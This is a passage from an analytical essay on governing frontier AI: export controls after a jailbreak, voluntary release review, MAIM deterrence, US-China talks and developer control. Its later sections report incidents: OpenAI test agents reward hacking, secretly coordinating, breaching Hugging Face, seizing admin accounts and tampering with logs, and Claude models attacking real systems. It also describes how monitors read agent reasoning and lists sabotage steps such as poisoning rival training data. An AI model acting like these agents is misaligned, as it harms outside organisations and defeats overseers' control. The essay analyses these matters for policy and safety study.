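Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product to be available again. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also called the government's response disproportionate. Other specialists without that connection shared her view. Steptoe mentions an open letter in which security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. But Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration that the models'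 reach into federal and financial systems was very concerning.

The officials had reason to take even a minor bypass seriously. Only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from abilities like those of Mythos 5, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Amazon's technique was not universal, however. On the public evidence, officials had grounds to demand a repair and further tests, but a much weaker case for cutting off every foreigner within hours.

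### The terms of return

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the controls if circumstances changed.

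Four days later, he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, so customers had been able to use it for only about three of its first 22 days. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government over which other domestic and foreign partners could have access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

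The company also made wider promises to give government testers earlier access to important models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and compute for joint research. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded the officials.

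Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for jailbreaks. Their draft has four criteria:

1. How much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do.
2. How many kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
4. How easily someone could discover it.

Amazon's technique would probably score low on at least the first, because weaker models produced the same results. Such a scale would let a government and a company argue about a score instead of whether any bypass is acceptable, though a scale written by developers would not establish who makes the final decision.

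### Voluntary review under pressure

Ten days before the order on Fable 5, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a different arrangement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed agencies to develop secret tests of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and to work with officials to choose those partners.

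The 30 days therefore come before a restricted release, not necessarily before a public one. According to an analysis on the legal website Just Security, a developer and the government could limit a model to a few trusted partners indefinitely. The order also left the agencies to define which models are covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system could miss important models if a major developer declined to take part or the agencies set the criteria too narrowly.

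Officials next asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to release it to everyone that day. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on about 8 July. Later that month, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government.

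The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only, because companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler's testimony supports this. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, but this does not stop officials from using other laws to pressure a company.

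The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of Trump, also worries about favouritism. An administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or approve a friendly company's model before a rival's. The think tank presents these cases as hypothetical, but secrecy would make them hard to detect. The administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two sources are not independent.

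Despite the review, Anthropic and OpenAI released at least four major models between them from September to November. The government's power is more visible in its ability to delay a model or choose its first users than in any lasting refusal to allow a release.

### Which rules are binding?

| Measure | Force on companies | Main power over release |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Early government access and help in choosing trusted partners |
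| US export controls | Binding, but of disputed scope | A licence for foreign access |
| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | None; companies promise controls and audits |
| EU AI Act | Binding for models on the EU market | The European Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding | None; developers must publish safety information and report incidents |
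| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | None; developers have duties similar to those in California |

The White House Accord is a one-page document that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise the companies. The accord also does not name the auditors or specify what they should test.

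After a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to target dates for hiring their auditors (the end of 2026) and putting minimum internal standards in place (31 January 2027), according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Officials can now check whether a company is late, but they cannot use the Accord to stop it from releasing a model. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compares the Accord with the voluntary promises President Biden obtained from many of the same firms in 2023. He finds the Accord stronger in one respect, because the companies also committed to embedding outside experts who can raise the alarm.

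The European Union has much clearer legal powers. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train normally counts as posing a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. If the developer disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

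A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the Commission can remove a model only from the European market. Europe can therefore make release costly for a leading developer, even without having one of its own, but it cannot stop people in the United States or China from using the model.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation but cannot veto a release. Stronger measures were still only proposals in late November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California had announced plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan had updated her FRONTIER Act to set minimum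 national rules and cover catastrophic risks from recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, so it does not claim the final decision for itself. This support also makes its objection to the June order more credible than a general complaint about regulation.

None of the American measures can stop a foreign company from releasing an equally capable model. If the US government keeps a dangerous ability from the public, the restriction may work only until a Chinese developer catches up and publishes its model's weights. The restriction can also give other countries a reason to want their own models, as DeepLearning.AI argues about the June order, which cut off allies along with adversaries.

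### Use inside the company

When a model is withheld from the public, its developer can usually still use it, as Anthropic could with Mythos from February to June 2026. The June order was a partial exception because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American ones, from both models.

The developer may gain an advantage from this period. If an unreleased model makes its research *g* times as fast, and it uses the model for *T* months before its rivals have anything similar, it gains

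(*g* − 1) × *T* months

of ordinary progress over them. With four months of exclusive use, a model that made research 1.2 times as fast would give the developer an extra 0.8 months. If the model doubled the speed of research, the gain would be four months, as large as a typical lead between American companies. One new model probably adds much less than that today.

Rivals also cannot use a withheld model to write their own code. A developer can keep part of this advantage after a general release if the model's safeguards cover AI research. When Fable 5 came out, it was designed to give worse answers to questions about building powerful AI models, according to DeepLearning.AI. Such a restriction can slow dangerous work by others, but it also protects the developer's lead.

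A developer that keeps its best model private loses sales and learns less about how the model behaves with millions of users. A company that needs money may therefore be unable to keep the model private for long. Restricted release lets it earn some revenue from selected partners while still denying access to the wider public and most rivals.

The law regulates release much more than internal use. The executive order does not limit what a developer does with a model before or during the 30-day review. Duties under EU law apply mainly to models that companies put on the market, so many of them may not apply to a model used only internally. California comes closer to regulating internal use. It requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, but it cannot order them to stop.

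Amodei's proposed law would partly fill this gap because it also covers internal use. Until Congress passes such a law, an American developer can declare a model too dangerous to release and still use it to help build the next one.

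## Would rival states let one country reach superintelligence first?

A foreign government may worry more about a model that its developer keeps private than about one that anybody can buy. If Chinese leaders believed that an American company was about to build superintelligence, and that the US government could use it to disarm China, they would have reason to stop the project before it succeeded. American leaders would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. A lead could therefore provoke an attack, and the danger would be greatest just before the leading country built superintelligence.

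### Attacking before it is too late

Preventive action means attacking a rival now because it may be impossible to resist later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two kinds of superiority a rival might gain that could tempt a government to do this. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others while their nuclear weapons still worked, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation.

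A simple calculation shows what a threatened state has to weigh. Let *p* be the chance that the leader's project will succeed if nobody interferes, and *q* the chance that an attack will stop it. Let *w* be the chance that the attack starts a catastrophic war, and *d* the harm from the leader's success as a fraction of the harm from such a war. The state gains by attacking if

*w* < *q* × *p* × *d*

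Suppose the project has a 50% chance of success and an attack has a 60% chance of stopping it. If domination by the leader would be as bad as a catastrophic war, attacking makes sense as long as the risk of war is below 30%. If it would be only a tenth as bad, the limit is 3%.

The United States faced a choice of this kind in the early 1960s, when it considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack or, in the terms above, that *d* was too small. China tested its first bomb that October.

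Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have them, so an open attack by either on the other would carry a much higher risk of catastrophe.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that the threat of sabotage can keep any state from openly bidding for AI dominance, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

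Hendrycks and colleagues describe measures that range from covert operations to physical attacks. A state might escalate in this order:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and how close it is to success.
2. Hackers or disloyal employees secretly spoil the work, for instance by corrupting the training data so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down data centres, or the power and cooling they need.
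4. Missiles destroy the data centres.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that deterrence will work because sabotaging an AI project is easier than protecting one. A government that knows its rivals can ruin years of investment has little reason to try for a monopoly. The rivals have reason to carry out the threat whether or not the leader can control its AI, since an uncontrolled AI would endanger everybody and a controlled one would let the leader dominate the other states.

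Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate with the weapons that survived. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the rival's project succeeds, because afterwards it may be unable to. It has to recognise a dangerous project early and be able to disable enough of it to stop it. It also has to convince the rival that it will leave ordinary AI projects alone, since a country that expects to be attacked anyway gains nothing by holding back.

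Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM as the situation the leading AI powers are already in. American companies' behaviour in 2026 does not fit this very well. Anthropic published how much of its AI research Claude leads, which would be an odd choice if it expected a foreign government to attack it for automating that research. Companies may not expect an attack yet, but in that case the threat of one is not restraining them.

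### Could a rival find and stop the project in time?

Dispersed computing is one obstacle to stopping a rival by attacking its data centres. Training a frontier model requires large numbers of closely connected chips, so the data centre is a conspicuous target. But once training is finished, the developer can copy the weights to other sites and run thousands of automated researchers across many data centres. Some Chinese companies also train models on rented chips in Southeast Asia, so an American strike on those chips would hit a third country.

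If most of the danger comes from a few enormous training runs, though, an attacker could delay the project considerably by spoiling only those. But the delay might be short. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and carried on. A developer with good backups might recover from corrupted data even sooner. Sabotage would then have to continue for years, and each new operation could expose the attacker.

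Progress in software is even harder to see. A satellite can photograph a data centre under construction, but it cannot show that researchers have found a much better algorithm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is stronger.

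Hendrycks and colleagues would deal with this partly by making data centres more transparent to rivals. Inspectors might check how many chips a site has and whether it is running one huge training job. But the same access could help a rival copy the work or choose targets. Developers might also be unwilling to show inspectors the algorithms that give them their lead.

Fast progress would leave rivals little time to respond. Suppose a rival needs three months to notice that the leader's research has accelerated, agree on a response and carry it out. If the research runs ten times as fast as usual, the leader makes 30 months of ordinary progress in that time. At roughly twice the usual speed, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, it makes six months of progress. MAIM is therefore less effective against a sudden jump to superintelligence, which would frighten rivals most, than against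 a slow approach.

Governments would also have to agree on what justifies an attack. Automation of AI research increases gradually, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear test. Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, but no point in that rise is an obvious place for a foreign government to draw a line. If the line is vague, a developer may cross it by accident or believe it can safely go a little further.

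Hendrycks and colleagues want states to communicate clearly how they would escalate. They also call setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects "wicked problems", which have no final technical solution and need constant adjustment. Both points make MAIM look more like something governments would have to build than a stable situation that already exists.

Even a limited attack could lead to a much larger war. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. But that would also make a strike easier for a government to order. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar point about cyberattacks and conventional weapons, which a government may choose because it expects, perhaps wrongly, that the victim will not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

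Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is a poor deterrent if the victim thinks its own engineers made a mistake. AI agents make the cause even harder to identify. OpenAI's agents have already broken into other organisations' systems without being told to, so a government might mistake a runaway agent for a foreign attack, or an attacker might blame its own operation on a runaway agent.

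A frightened government could also protect its nuclear weapons by building more of them, keeping them ready to launch at short notice, or letting computers decide when to launch. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. These measures would make an accidental nuclear war more likely without slowing the leader's AI project.

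### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach artificial general intelligence first. Katzke and Futerman replied the following month, arguing that the assumptions that would justify a race to superintelligence also show why a country should not start one.

People who argue for racing to superintelligence assume that it will give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect their own survival. They conclude that the United States must build it before China does. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three further conclusions from them.

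- **War.** China would understand the danger of an American project just as well, and might attack before the project succeeded.
- **Loss of control.** An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. It could give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, and rapid growth is when control would be hardest.
- **Power at home.** Whoever controlled such an AI could also overpower domestic opponents, so a democracy might defeat its rivals and lose its own freedom.

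A country would have to survive all three dangers to win. The first depends partly on how close the race is. Katzke and Futerman think a country can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not realise how important superintelligence is, do not know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. China knows about American AI, so the United States could avoid that risk only if China believed it could win.

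China might hold back from attacking while its models are about seven months behind American ones, since its leaders could still hope to catch up. It would be less likely to hold back if the lead grew to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. A longer lead may therefore give the leading country more time for safety work but also give its rival more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a country would rather hold back as long as its rival does the same. The numbers in this invented example show how good each result is for one country:

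| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

With these values, holding back is the better choice if the country thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If racing alone were worth 3.5 instead of 3, it would need to be more than 67% sure. Good inspections could give it that confidence. But if its leaders believed they could win safely and valued victory at more than 4, they would race even against a rival they trusted completely.

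Much therefore depends on whether inspectors could detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. In 2026, however, the companies closest to the frontier sell their models to millions of customers and use the same models and kinds of chips for their own research. An inspector would have to distinguish an ordinary commercial product from a step towards superintelligence, when it might be both.

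A company's commercial AI development could also provoke an attack that its government had done nothing to invite. Beijing may not care whether OpenAI or the Pentagon owns a dangerous data centre in Texas. To reassure China, Washington would need the power to restrain its own companies, which the voluntary White House Accord does not give it.

### A large advantage that is not decisive

The trap is much weaker if superintelligence would make a country far stronger without letting it disarm a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a decisive advantage requires both an extremely rapid leap in military capability and a way to undermine nuclear deterrence. If capabilities improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level.

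China would then have less reason to risk a war, but the United States could still have good reasons to want the lead, including higher income, better cyber defences and more influence abroad. The risk of provoking a war would no longer be enough to make racing self-defeating. An AI that escaped human control might still do great damage even if it could not defeat a superpower, but Katzke and Futerman's argument that it would threaten the state's survival would no longer apply automatically.

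In the earlier calculation, if domination would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophic war, the state should not accept a war risk above 3%, which probably rules out missile strikes. A covert cyberattack with a 1% risk of war could still be worthwhile. A large but limited advantage might therefore lead to constant espionage and sabotage without open war.

It may well be impossible to tell in advance which kind of advantage superintelligence would bring. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat AI-based attempts to neutralise nuclear weapons, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. They add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to act in a crisis. Governments' beliefs about superintelligence may therefore matter more than its actual capabilities.

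Political language can strengthen that fear. A Chinese official who believed what Trump and Bessent said about winning would have to see American success as a disaster. Katzke and Futerman make the same criticism of Amodei, who in 2024 called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". People who exaggerate the benefits of winning to gain support at home may also give rivals a reason to attack.

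### Does a large lead make a deal easier?

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the United States should offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would give up the race in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that America would respect its independence. It would have a reason to accept because it would know that it could not catch up. Anthropic also expects a large American lead to improve the prospects for talks.

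A leading country with time to spare can offer its rivals more: it can slow down without being overtaken at once, share medical or economic benefits, and accept inspections. A follower with no chance of winning also has less to lose by agreeing to a deal. In a close race, either side may refuse because it expects to be in a stronger position a few months later.

The follower has to trust the leader to keep its promise even after the leader has become strong enough to break it. A weaker state may prefer to keep working on its own weapon, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected the Baruch Plan. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms agreements and make commitments binding, but countries would first have to trust the AI.

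The best time for an agreement may therefore be when the leader is far enough ahead to make racing unattractive, but the follower can still punish a broken promise. China's nuclear weapons, and perhaps its ability to sabotage data centres, would give Washington a reason to keep its word. If the lead became decisive, China would lose that protection. Aschenbrenner proposes offering terms only once victory is certain, but that might be too late.

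Both sides also need similar estimates of the lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 Trump said the US lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years. Public tests suggest a lead of several months. If Washington asks for concessions that a two-year lead might justify, and Beijing thinks it is only six months behind, they may fail to agree even though both would prefer a deal to a race.

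### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

In September, the two governments held their first dialogue on AI under that trade mechanism during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent led the American side. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

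Such a channel could prevent some of the misunderstandings that make MAIM dangerous. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It was unclear to him how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the channel's value would depend on how the text defined an incident and on who answered at each end.

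Trump agreed to the channel but refused to slow down. After the September summit, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead. He also gave the lead as a reason not to share technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought this confidence gave Trump more freedom to approve talks, but he considered an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

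According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted them to reduce risks while they continued to compete. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

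After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

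The promise could still be useful, especially if it discouraged automated nuclear launch. But it would not stop either country from developing superintelligence, or stop a person from ordering an attack on a rival's data centre. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the promise had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. He also wanted American companies to keep their lead because he saw that as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

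Trump's public position shifted during the trip. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. In a Fox News interview that week, he said he and Xi both wanted AI rules for safety, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. On 20 November he announced they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a significant change for a president who had said regulation would help China, but adds that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

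Officials scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described the likely agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed common definitions of serious risk and loss of control, and rules on which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one fails to do so. These rules would make the incident channel much more useful. Yuyuan Tantian also called for more countries to have a voice in AI governance, and reported that cooperation looked more likely than it had a few months earlier.

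The proposed agenda did not include a limit on the speed of AI development. Amodei had combined a call for pacing with measures to keep China behind, and Beijing had already dismissed his call as a "Cold War playbook". China might object less to slowing down than to a plan that would preserve America's lead. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Washington could try offering restraint now, without first gaining a much larger lead.

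The events of 2026 give only limited support to the idea that a large lead makes agreement easier. Trump's belief in a large American lead may have made him more willing to talk, but he also used that lead as an argument against slowing down and sharing technology. Hacks by AI agents had given both governments a reason to want a hotline, whoever was ahead. Xi asked for cooperation when Chinese models were only months behind, so China was willing to negotiate while it still had hope of catching up.

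## Does the leading developer control the system it builds?

A state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence might place itself at the top of a world hierarchy. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escaped human control could take that place instead. In that case, being first would give the leading country or company no power.

### Owning, stopping and directing

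People who say that a leading developer controls its AI may mean that it owns the model, that it can stop the model, or that it directs the model. A developer owns a model if it holds the legal rights and keeps the weights to itself. It can stop the model if it knows where every copy is running and can shut each one down. It directs the model if the model does what the developer wants, including when nobody is watching.

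Owning an AI system, directing it and being able to stop it often do not go together. In June 2026 the US government stopped Fable 5, which it did not own. A customer can direct a model that it only rents. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would keep its legal rights but could not stop the copy. OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July and could shut them down once it knew what they were doing, but it had not directed them to attack anyone.

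### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the test in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to isolate a model from other systems, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

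The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the software. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check methods, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

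Reward hacking means getting a reward in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI later found that the research model behind most of the attack had cheated more and more during part of its training and was sometimes rewarded for it. The company's own training may therefore have encouraged the behaviour.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then took part anyway. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined. A few refused. One hesitated because it had no permission to harm a real company, then treated the word "GO" from another agent as authorisation.

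### Eight weeks of warning signs

There had been earlier signals, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team noticed, but the people who handled later incidents did not understand how serious it was |
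| 27 June | Used a shared internal service to communicate and reach other systems | Staff traced the activity to a test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff repaired the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19 and 20 July | Took over a research cluster inside OpenAI | A security alert led staff to the agents, and they stopped the tests |

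Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its data was safe. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its staff had seen the first signs.

OpenAI was able to stop its models, but it acted late, and the shutdown took several more days and more than one attempt. By 23 July, staff had reported that all use of the research model and closely related models had ended, but on 29 July they found another version still running. They also had to delete 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

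OpenAI already had AI monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them for much of its training and most of its staff's coding with AI, but not for these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors, which it refined with hindsight, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

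An earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The outside investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could examine, agreed on the questions with them and could remove confidential details, although METR states that any important removals are noted in the report. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. Their agreement also excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

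### Three incidents at Anthropic

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic started to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found six runs in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, affecting three organisations in total. The earliest was from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. By the end of July, Anthropic had got in touch with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

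Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The models were supposed to break into a fictional target and went after real ones instead. They reacted differently when they found evidence of this:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and did not stop.
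- Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned that it must be in a simulation. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a reasonable description of how they began, because the models had false information. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after discovering that the information was false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions on the internet, this time in a test that deliberately gave it access, so a connection left open by mistake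 could not explain them.

Anthropic was harsher in a later assessment, writing that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a test with a faulty setup and no legitimate solution, to see whether a model will stop.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that is not Claude's general rate of misbehaviour, because the review covered only cybersecurity tests. Even a very low rate can matter to a company that runs a great many agents. If each run has a probability *p* of a serious incident, *N* runs will produce

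*p* × *N* incidents on average

If a safeguard makes incidents 100 times rarer per agent, but the company then runs 100 times as many agents, the expected number of incidents stays the same. Agents that communicate can also make a single failure much larger. At OpenAI, one agent found a way into Hugging Face, and hundreds of others used it within hours.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The list can include only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded, so it cannot measure how common such incidents are.

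### How much the incidents reveal about future systems

OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast by the head of one company, and neither OpenAI's report nor METR's includes a test of it.

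The July agents were trying to get a higher score, which is one good reason not to treat them as small versions of a system that aims to overthrow its makers. They also interfered with each other, and by 13 July they still had not found a general way to deceive the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the METR and Redwood inquiry, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

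Still, the agents stole credentials and seized administrator accounts as steps towards that score. A more capable system could do a lot of harm in the same way without any hostile purpose. It might also be harder to catch. The July agents tampered with records of their actions, but METR found no sign that they tried to disguise their written reasoning, which is what OpenAI's monitors read.

Newer models might also behave better. In Anthropic's three incidents, only the most recent model stopped on its own. But the models faced different tests, and Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases.

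### Why a lead can make control harder

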